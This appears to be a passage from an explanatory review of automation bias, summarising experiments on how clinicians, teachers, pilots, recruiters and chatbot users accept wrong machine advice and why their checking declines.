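| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The physicians did much better overall, and 37 of the 46 improved, but their catch rate fell by about a third. They also did slightly worse than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5% of the decisions.

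In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source CORA cited supported its wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did. This could mean that a plausible source persuades experts to accept a wrong answer. But the physicians rated the sources themselves, and those already leaning towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favourably as a result.

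Chanda and colleagues call this reliance discriminating because physicians kept their right answers in 64.6% of the cases where CORA's advice was wrong, and indiscriminate deference would have brought that figure close to zero. That seems fair, but every physician had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, which probably made them harder to sway than a physician who reads the machine's diagnosis first.

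### Would they have followed a colleague?

People defer to each other as well as to machines. An expert who accepts a wrong suggestion from a computer might also have accepted it from a colleague, so the error may not be specific to machines.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work, a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In one version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was harsh. In the other only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had proposed the mark, and told the others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured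 how far it was from the fair one.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points. With harsh marks, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had proposed the mark and 1.6 when they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the 22% in the paper's abstract. With lenient marks, they were off by an average of about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant.

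The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, omits the result for lenient marks. Teachers deferred more to the algorithm than to a colleague when the proposed mark was too harsh, but treated the two much the same when it was too generous. Whoever proposed the mark, they corrected generous marks less fully than harsh ones. In these numbers, having a proposed mark at all had the larger effect. Even with the answers already checked off, teachers on average corrected only about half of the error in harsh marks, and less in lenient ones. The experiment had no group without a proposed mark, but it is hard to believe that teachers working from the checked answers alone would have been so far off.

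Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less secure than their main result. They attribute over half of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief that the algorithm was able. Yet they report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both versions, with a smaller gap for harsh marks. It is hard to see how a lower opinion of the algorithm's ability could make teachers defer to it more. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as suggestive.

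Public officials may be no more likely to accept a conclusion from an algorithm than the same conclusion from a human expert. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, an article about algorithms in government, had raised the possibility that decision-makers would defer to algorithms without justification. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They presented people with a prediction that other evidence called into question. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Neither civil servants nor members of the public were more inclined to follow the prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm.

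The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, which may have made them warier than officials elsewhere. The result also leaves open how much both groups over-relied on advice in general. Together with the Greek experiment, it suggests that belief in machines as such explains only a small part of how professionals respond to a wrong recommendation. The rest looks like ordinary deference to a suggestion they have already been given. This is still a concern for hospitals and schools, because software, unlike a colleague, makes a suggestion every time.

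### What experience changes

Experience helped radiologists in Dratsch's experiment a good deal, but even the very experienced were often wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Of 12 films with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist rated about two correctly and a very experienced one between five and six. Inexperienced readers were also more likely to follow suggestions that made a film look more suspicious than it was. On the researchers' scale of bias towards such suggestions, they averaged 4.0, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The most experienced group had only five people, so the exact size of their advantage is uncertain.

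The inexperienced readers' deference was reasonable given their beliefs. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, they typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. They overrated the AI because the researchers had shown them ten correct suggestions in a row.

In one small study, false AI findings swayed less experienced readers but did not appear to sway very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI and once without. On some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 with it. The count fell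 from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

Familiarity with the particular thing the machine gets wrong may explain why veterans resist a false aneurysm but accept a wrong BI-RADS category. The AI's false alarms included normal variations in the arteries, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small vessel branches off. Someone who has seen hundreds of these can recognise one and dismiss it. A wrong category on a scale of suspicion is harder to refute, since the film may look nearly as much like one grade as the next. Sarter and Schroeder's result also fits, as their pilots suffered most from wrong advice about the kinds of icing they did not know well. If this explanation is right, years in the job are a rough proxy for the familiarity that protects an expert.

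Familiarity helps only if the person looks at the evidence. Alberdi's professional readers missed cancers because nothing on the film directed them to the right place. Mosier's pilots could all have read the engine instruments correctly if they had checked them. So expertise probably reduces commission errors more than omission errors, although none of these experiments compared experts and novices on both.

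Years of experience made no significant difference among the Greek teachers. The extra deference to harsh algorithmic marks appeared among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the rest are uncertain, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about them. If the differences are real, the teachers a school would naturally choose to supervise its marking software are the most inclined to let a harsh mark stand.

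### Errors planted at unrealistic rates

Researchers plant errors because real ones are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which an AI assisting pathologists was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). By comparison, Alberdi's software was wrong about half of the cancers, Dratsch's suggestions were wrong on 30% of the films after the training set, and the ChatGPT recommendations in Pakistan contained errors in half of the cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of a remedy, again put errors into three of six cases.

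An average score from such an experiment is weak evidence of whether a clinic would be better off without the machine. With CORA, whose errors were real, physicians gained about 16 points when it was right and lost about 18 when it was wrong. If those two effects stayed the same at any error rate, CORA would have to be wrong nearly half the time before physicians did better without it. An experiment in which half of the recommendations are wrong is therefore almost the worst case. Only results for the wrong cases, such as the 21% against 46% in Alberdi's study, carry over to practice.

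Even that may not carry over unchanged to ordinary work, because people's behaviour depends on how often they meet errors. A radiologist who sees a bad suggestion on every third film has more reason to be suspicious than one whose software has been right for a month, so the experiments may understate how readily people follow a mistake in practice. They may also overstate it, because participants with no patient to harm may check less than usual and may assume that researchers would not give them a faulty tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also notes that Dratsch's study used a simulated system, so it measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

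The lung pathology trial gives some idea of how often experts accept wrong conclusions when the AI's error rate is realistic. Pathologists lost accuracy with the AI in 32 observations, 12 of which met a strict definition of adopting its error. The AI made 120 wrong predictions, so by that definition pathologists adopted about one in ten, far fewer than the planted-error studies would suggest. But the trial came from the AI's developers, and their definition may leave out cases in which the AI's error misled a pathologist less directly. And 12 errors, spread over several tasks and pathologists with different amounts of experience, are too few to show who is most at risk.

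## Why do people check less when a machine is usually right?

People who use a reliable machine usually have other work to do, and they give their attention to that. As long as nothing seems to go wrong, they have no reason to look back at the machine, so they check it less and less. This explanation has the best experimental support. It is harder to say how much people's dislike of effort, their respect for the machine's ability, and a weaker sense of responsibility contribute.

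### Attention moves to other tasks

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system occasionally missed a fault, which participants were supposed to notice and correct. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower every ten minutes for others.

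People whose system had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose system's reliability varied. The gap appeared only after about 20 minutes, so it probably reflects something people learned during the session rather than an attitude they arrived with. When people had no task except watching the gauges, they detected nearly every failure. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and people missed failures because they were busy with something else.

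The system in that experiment failed often. In a 1996 follow-up, Molloy and Parasuraman made it fail only once per session, which is closer to ordinary life. People who also had other tasks to do still often missed the failure, especially when it came late in the session.

A missed failure does not prove that someone stopped looking, because people can look at a display without taking it in. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found more direct evidence that people look less. They gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths, and arranged for it to miss a conflict. Controllers who also missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. This is what one would expect if the aid had drawn their eyes away from the radar, although less attentive controllers might have missed the conflict even without the aid.

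Studies of partly automated cars, in which the driver still has to watch the road, show the same shift in attention less consistently than the laboratory work would suggest. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road.

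### How the habit reinforces itself

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built these findings into a model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A person with several tasks shifts some attention away from the automated one. The machine is usually right, so nothing bad happens, and the person takes this as a sign that the choice was safe and shifts a little more. If they notice a failure, they trust the machine less and go back to checking it. The strength of this cycle depends on the person, the situation and the machine. According to the review, experts are prone to complacency too, and simple practice does not overcome it.

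A formula from Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, helps to explain the first step. It gives the probability that someone looks at a particular display as

P = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, effort is how hard it is to look at, expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is to show something new, and value is how much the information matters. On the Royal Majesty, value was very high, but the other three factors made the officers less likely to check the GPS receiver. Its warning letters were small, it was in another room, and the officers no longer expected it to show anything new. Each look that shows nothing new lowers expectancy further, while the other factors stay the same.

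People can also overrate a machine because they check it less. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in every 1,000 conclusions. Someone who checks half of the conclusions, and catches 60% of the errors among them, will find about 15 errors and may think the program is 98.5% accurate. If they later check only one conclusion in ten, they will find about 3 errors, and the program will seem 99.7% accurate although it hasn't improved. The mistake is dividing the errors found by all 1,000 conclusions instead of by the number checked, which would give the same 3% both times. But few people keep count of their checks, and an error they don't check looks the same to them as a correct answer.

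This also explains why varying reliability kept people alert in the 1993 experiment. Each time the system became less reliable, people noticed more failures and checked more, which restarted the cycle. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from networks of simple units, that reproduces both basic complacency and the effect of varying reliability. It suggests that researchers can explain the pattern without assuming that careless people have a special kind of personality, although a simulation can fit the data without working the way people do.

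If people become more careful after noticing a failure, they should handle the first failure worse than later ones. Wickens argues that they do, because the first is totally unexpected. He describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good suggestions, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another, and the participants resolved fewer conflicts than when the aid was right. This shows that a first failure harms performance, but not that a second would harm it less. The studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed gave mixed evidence on whether people handle the first failure worse than later ones. The dispute matters less in practice than it seems to, because someone using a very reliable machine may meet only one serious failure.

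### Effort, ability and responsibility

Competing tasks don't fully explain why people check less. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed more of the events it failed to mention than people without it did. They also followed the aid when it was wrong, even though their training and the other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Researchers have offered three explanations for this behaviour, some with better evidence than others.

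People may check less to save effort. Checking a recommendation is often almost as much work as producing one. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people rely less on an AI when its answers are easy to verify, which fits this explanation. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that people need an incentive to examine the machine's output. Yet in 1993, the people whose only task was to watch the gauges still checked them. They had little else to spend effort on, so how much effort people are willing to make may depend on what else they could do with it.

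People may also check less because they think the machine is better at the task than they are. In the mammography study, the inexperienced radiologists thought the AI was far more able than they were, and they followed its wrong suggestions most often. But respect for machines in general explains much less. In Spatola's experiments, advice from human experts influenced people's decisions more than advice from algorithms did. The Greek teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm and corrected the algorithm's harsh marks more fully. People probably defer to a particular tool because they believe it has a good record, and seldom because it is a computer.

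The last explanation is that people feel less responsible when a machine shares the task, much as members of a group may each do less because they expect the others to make up for it. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Those pilots may already have been more conscientious, so the study does not show that feeling accountable made them check. Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent it. But a team may fail for the same reason an individual does, because everyone is looking at the same screen.

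Organisations can weaken responsibility too. Spatola argues that when time is short, managers set productivity targets and superiors endorse the system, relying on it becomes rational socially as well as mentally. An official who wrongly overrules the machine has to explain why, but can blame the machine after wrongly agreeing with it. This seems plausible, but none of the experiments above measured it directly.

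### Do better machines get less scrutiny?

If uneventful experience makes people check less, they should check a more reliable machine less, and each of its errors should do more harm. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested this in a simulated military targeting task with more and less reliable aids. When the aid recommended a decision, wrong advice harmed performance more if the aid was usually right. The difference was less clear for aids that only presented information.

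A machine can also be "better" because it does more of the job, and the same trade-off seems to apply. Wickens calls it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. He and three colleagues reviewed 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. In his example, a collision-avoidance system with a low degree of automation displays all the nearby aircraft, one with a higher degree picks out the most threatening aircraft, and one with a still higher degree tells the pilot to climb.

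The team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely the ranks matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. The harm was concentrated at the step where the system moves from describing the situation to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared aids on both sides of that step, the correlations were +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, so its exact size means little. But it is consistent with Sarter and Schroeder's finding that wrong advice hurt pilots' performance most when the display gave commands.

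In one of Wickens's experiments, people moved a simulated robot arm past hazards by hand, by hand with an orange line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice and then six trials in which the guidance was perfect. On the seventh trial, the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot group, which had done best on the earlier trials, now did worst. The group that steered along the line by hand had done somewhat better than the unaided group, and its performance fell little when the line was wrong. People have to look where the line goes to steer along it, but not to watch an autopilot follow it.

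It is unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory, since most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The number of competing tasks also made no clear difference to the trade-off, which is a problem for an explanation based on competition for attention. Wickens concedes that the link between more automation and a poorer grasp of the situation was weak, and that a correlation does not establish a cause. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict performance in complex systems at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

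Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes the strongest claim of this sort, that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions by the human and the AI together. It starts with a simple model in which a worker must accept or reject a job candidate who is either good or bad. A right decision has a payoff of 1. The worker can act on a machine's signal or examine the candidate, which always gives the right answer but reduces the payoff by C. The worker therefore examines the candidate only if the signal leaves the probability that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, a worker who is 90% sure will not check, and one who is 70% sure will.

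A more accurate machine gives more signals that seem conclusive, so the worker checks less often, and some of those signals are wrong. With C at 0.2 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates, Dell’Acqua's equations give these results:

| Machine's accuracy alone | Share of candidates the worker examines | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
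| 85% | 32% | 4.1% |
| 97% | 6% | 1.2% |

In the model, the worker makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because they check everything, few with an excellent one, and the most with a machine in between. This is sensible for the worker, who saves more by checking less than they lose through errors. The firm may disagree if it bears most of the cost of those errors. The model exaggerates the effect by assuming that a check always finds the truth, as Dell'Acqua acknowledges. If checks could fail, workers would make some mistakes even with a useless machine, though a better machine could still sometimes make the result worse.

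To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because the applications came from a survey of adult skills that had measured this ability. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew its accuracy and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

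The recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than any other group, including the one with no AI. They also followed their AI less often than recruiters with the 85% AI did, and made better decisions on average. But the difference in accuracy was significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions. So part of the 75% group's advantage may come from being more confident when it was right, or less confident when it was wrong. The comparison also involved only about 80 people after Dell'Acqua excluded those who failed an attention check.

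People have overstated the result. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In fact, recruiters did better with either imperfect AI than with none. A firm choosing between the 85% AI and no AI should have chosen the AI, and the experiment gives only weak grounds for preferring the 75% AI to the 85% one.

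The weaker AI's advantage came mostly from recruiters who said they had considerable experience. They were more willing to depart from its advice, and doing so improved their decisions. With the perfect AI, the same willingness made them do worse than novices. Whether an expert's independence helps therefore depends on how good the machine is, which most workplaces cannot measure as precisely as Dell'Acqua could.

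### What happens over weeks and months

Laboratory sessions last hours, but people may use the same system at work for years. Spatola's later experiments give some idea of how reliance builds up. People who received direct answers came to rely on the AI more over time than people whose AI helped them to deliberate. When the AI then gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola summarises these results in a policy article without giving the size of the effect, so the article is evidence that reliance weakens error detection but gives little indication of how much.

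Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's behalf, and by default the user must approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often users let it run without any approval. According to Blockchain News, new users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

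These figures could be good news or bad. Someone who has used an agent hundreds of times may know when it tends to go wrong, and may watch for those moments instead of approving a long series of harmless steps. Approving every step is also weak evidence of scrutiny, since a person can click "yes" without reading. But waiting for something to look wrong is close to the primary/backup inversion that Wiener and Curry described in pilots, and it catches only errors that look wrong. The rise in interruptions may also have a simpler cause. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they turn approval off, they can stop it only by interrupting.

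The change may not come from trust alone. Some users may be adjusting the default settings to their taste as they learn what the agent can do, according to the study text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026). The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February 2026 had averaged about five sessions a day. Such users probably liked the agent more than those who gave up on it, and might have trusted it more from the start.

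The agent was also improving. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that, among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer interventions, so the drop does not show that anyone became careless. To find out whether people did, Anthropic would have to count the mistakes that users let through, which neither approvals nor interruptions measure.

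## What do speed and confident wording add?

People check a machine less as they get used to it, but a chatbot's answer might discourage questions the first time someone reads it. It arrives within seconds, which may leave people no time to form their own view. Its confident tone gives them no cue to doubt it, and its smooth prose can make a wrong explanation feel easy to follow. Two sets of experiments from 2026 found that people readily accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but neither varied speed, tone and fluency separately, so they don't show how much each one matters.

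### Answers that are secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe three preregistered experiments (they filed their predictions in advance) with 1,372 participants. Each person was given seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. If it cost ten, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

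Most participants had a ChatGPT window beside the puzzles, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Either way, it sounded confident and added a short rationale.

The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom worked without ChatGPT. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The share of puzzles that people solved, including those on which they did not consult it, was as follows, with the third experiment alongside:

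| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% overstates ChatGPT's influence, because more than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and many of those people had presumably fallen for the same tempting answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted ChatGPT on only 53% of the puzzles it would get wrong, so if their other answers were unaffected, consulting it when it was wrong lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

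People with ChatGPT were also more confident, at 77.0 on a 100-point scale against 65.3 for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because they solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, even though ChatGPT was wrong half the time. That was five percentage points more than people without it, while their confidence was nearly twelve points higher.

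In the second experiment, with 485 participants, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to increase reliance on ChatGPT. The limit made people worse at solving puzzles alone (32.6% correct against 46.9%), but they consulted ChatGPT slightly less often. They followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). The hurried group successfully overrode wrong advice less often, mostly because people who rejected the advice then got the puzzle wrong themselves.

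The third experiment, with 450 participants, tested a remedy for over-trust. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of everything it told them.

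Even so, wrong advice still lowered people's scores considerably. With incentives and feedback, people solved 45.5% of the puzzles when ChatGPT was wrong, 18.7 points below their score without it. The gap was 11.7 points for people given neither. Incentives and feedback improved people's own reasoning more than their resistance to bad advice. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave also introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped.

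Across the three experiments, people who consulted ChatGPT when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still failed 7.1% of the time. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people adopted wrong answers over 80% of the time, which is slightly above the first experiment's figure and well above the combined 73.2%.

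### A third system of thought, or a trusted source?

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. They distinguish two ways of using it. In *cognitive offloading*, a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. In *cognitive surrender*, a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation.

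The experiments don't reliably distinguish these, because they recorded people's answers but not their thinking. Shaw and Nave counted anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, including someone who worked on the puzzle, settled on ten cents, and then saw ChatGPT agree, or someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing.

A simpler explanation is that people took advice from a source that had usually been right and could not have known that the researchers had tampered with it. This explanation also predicts that their accuracy would rise and fall with ChatGPT's and that they would feel surer after consulting it. It fits the finding that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5.

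Shaw and Nave included feedback in their third experiment to help settle this. If people defer because they believe the AI is accurate, seeing its errors should make them defer less. The feedback did reduce deference, but participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw, and Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender persists.

A person with a good opinion of ChatGPT might reasonably need more than seven puzzles to change it, though. Suppose someone has asked it 20 questions and found 19 of the answers right. In the experiment it then gets three right and three wrong. Its overall record is now 22 out of 26, or 85%, still better than the 64% that people with incentives scored alone. But anyone who has just seen three wrong answers in six ought to suspect that this ChatGPT differs from the one they know, and to give the recent errors more weight.

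The simpler explanation has more trouble accounting for how little effort checking took. Adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes a few seconds, and people were being paid to get it right. But people also fail to do such sums without AI, which is why the puzzles are famous, so the experiments don't show that ChatGPT made participants lazier than they would have been. To show that, Shaw and Nave would have needed to give some participants the same wrong answers from a human adviser with an equally good record. The experiments with Greek teachers and Dutch civil servants suggest that the difference between AI and human advice might be small.

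The behaviour is therefore well established, but none of the paper's results require describing it as a third system. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Someone who cannot check an answer can still decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people decline to answer when they can ask an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could leave any question unanswered.

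The team chose the questions so that the AI would fail. The questions were about details that people rarely write about online, so a language model trained mostly on online text tends to invent them. Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiments, was wrong almost every time. The results therefore don't measure how often AI is wrong in general. Three stronger models all failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

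In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the team ran the experiment again with recorded wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money for some participants. They gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. In the fourth experiment, a reminder of these terms accompanied every question. Out of every 100 questions, people responded as follows:

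| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI, no money | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, money | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI, money | 8 | 16 | 76 |

Across the three experiments, people who had no money at stake got 9.2% of questions right with the AI and 27.5% without it. If they had asked the AI only when they had no idea of the answer, their scores would not have fallen. Many must have dropped an answer they had, or never looked for one they could have found.

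Their confidence rose sharply anyway. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, people without money at stake rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it, about two and a half times as high. The abstract's phrase "nearly doubled" better describes the result for people with money at stake (73.5 against 37.7).

Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, they asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, got more right, and declined more often. But at the rates offered, the average person with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but none of the three experiments showed this.

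In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries at the top of search results. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. The result was similar when people had to ask for the AI's answer, probably because they asked about nearly every question anyway.

According to Marcoccia and colleagues, this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance in hindsight, and their objection applies here. Someone who believes that a chatbot is right 80% of the time on such questions expects to gain six cents by repeating its answer and nothing by declining. The participants overestimated the chatbot's reliability on this kind of question, but few people know that language models are weak on questions like the colour of a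 cartoon turtle.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people's rate of declining to answer would fall as far if the AI were usually right. If it did, this would often do no harm, since most of their answers would be correct. It would do harm where the AI's errors cluster, because almost nobody would decline to answer there, even though declining would be the best response.

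They also contrast their result with earlier research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. But those experiments usually ask people for their own estimate first. Marcoccia and colleagues did not, so many participants may have had no estimate of their own when they saw the AI's answer.

Three explanations fit their data, and they say the experiments cannot distinguish between them. People may trust the AI, an available answer may make them feel they have less to lose by committing, or a fluent answer may remove the feeling that would otherwise make them pause.

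### Do people trust a fast answer more?

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, varied speed on its own. In their first two experiments, about 600 people imagined consulting either a colleague or an algorithm to predict students' success or product sales. They read that each prediction had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause". People rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones, but rated an algorithm's slow predictions as slightly less accurate than quick ones.

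A third experiment suggested why. Most people thought that predicting sales was hard for a human (81%) and easy for an algorithm (79%). They took a long pause as a sign of effort in both cases, but effort made only the colleague's predictions seem better. On a seven-point scale, the colleague's rating rose from 3.34 for quick predictions to 4.85 for slow ones, while the algorithm's fell from 4.91 to 4.69.

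The effect may grow with use. In another experiment, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, and each person saw either only fast predictions or only slow ones. People rated the fast predictions 0.44 points higher for the first match and 0.78 points higher for the last. The gap widened because ratings of the slow predictions fell, while ratings of the fast ones hardly changed.

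These experiments measured perceived accuracy, which may differ from scrutiny. Participants read about a delay instead of experiencing one, and most of the experiments gave them nothing to check. In a later experiment with real incentives, which was closer to a decision at work, people were more willing to rely on fast sports predictions than slow ones.

Slow answers can also seem better. When Efendić and colleagues told people that a prediction was difficult because there was little information, people rated slow predictions as more accurate, whether a person or an algorithm made them. *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, a Neuroscience News press report on a study of AI response times, raises the worry that people who take a long wait as a sign of quality may trust a slow system too much. Many chatbots now pause over hard questions. If people read the pause as careful thought,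 making a chatbot slower could increase their trust without improving its answers.

A pause might also help people judge an answer well, because it gives them time to think. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) considered this for algorithms that inform important decisions, such as whether to grant parole, and reported their result in the title, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. People who form their own answer while waiting can compare it with the machine's, but those who only wait may just be more impressed when the machine's answer comes.

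Shaw and Nave gave people less time to think, but ChatGPT was equally fast for everyone, so the time limit does not test the effect of ChatGPT's speed.

### Does it matter how sure the machine sounds?

In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw suggests why a confident tone might matter. He says AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt", and rarely says that a subject is outside its area. Human experts hesitate, qualify their claims, and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to weigh the advice. This is plausible, but his experiments cannot support it, because ChatGPT's wrong answers always sounded confident.

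In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. This shows that when advice always sounds equally certain, people can learn little from its tone and have to find the errors some other way.

A direct test would give people the same answer with and without a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but". It would have to measure trust in right and wrong answers separately, because a hedge may make people doubt both. It would also have to vary wording independently of accuracy, which neither set of experiments did.

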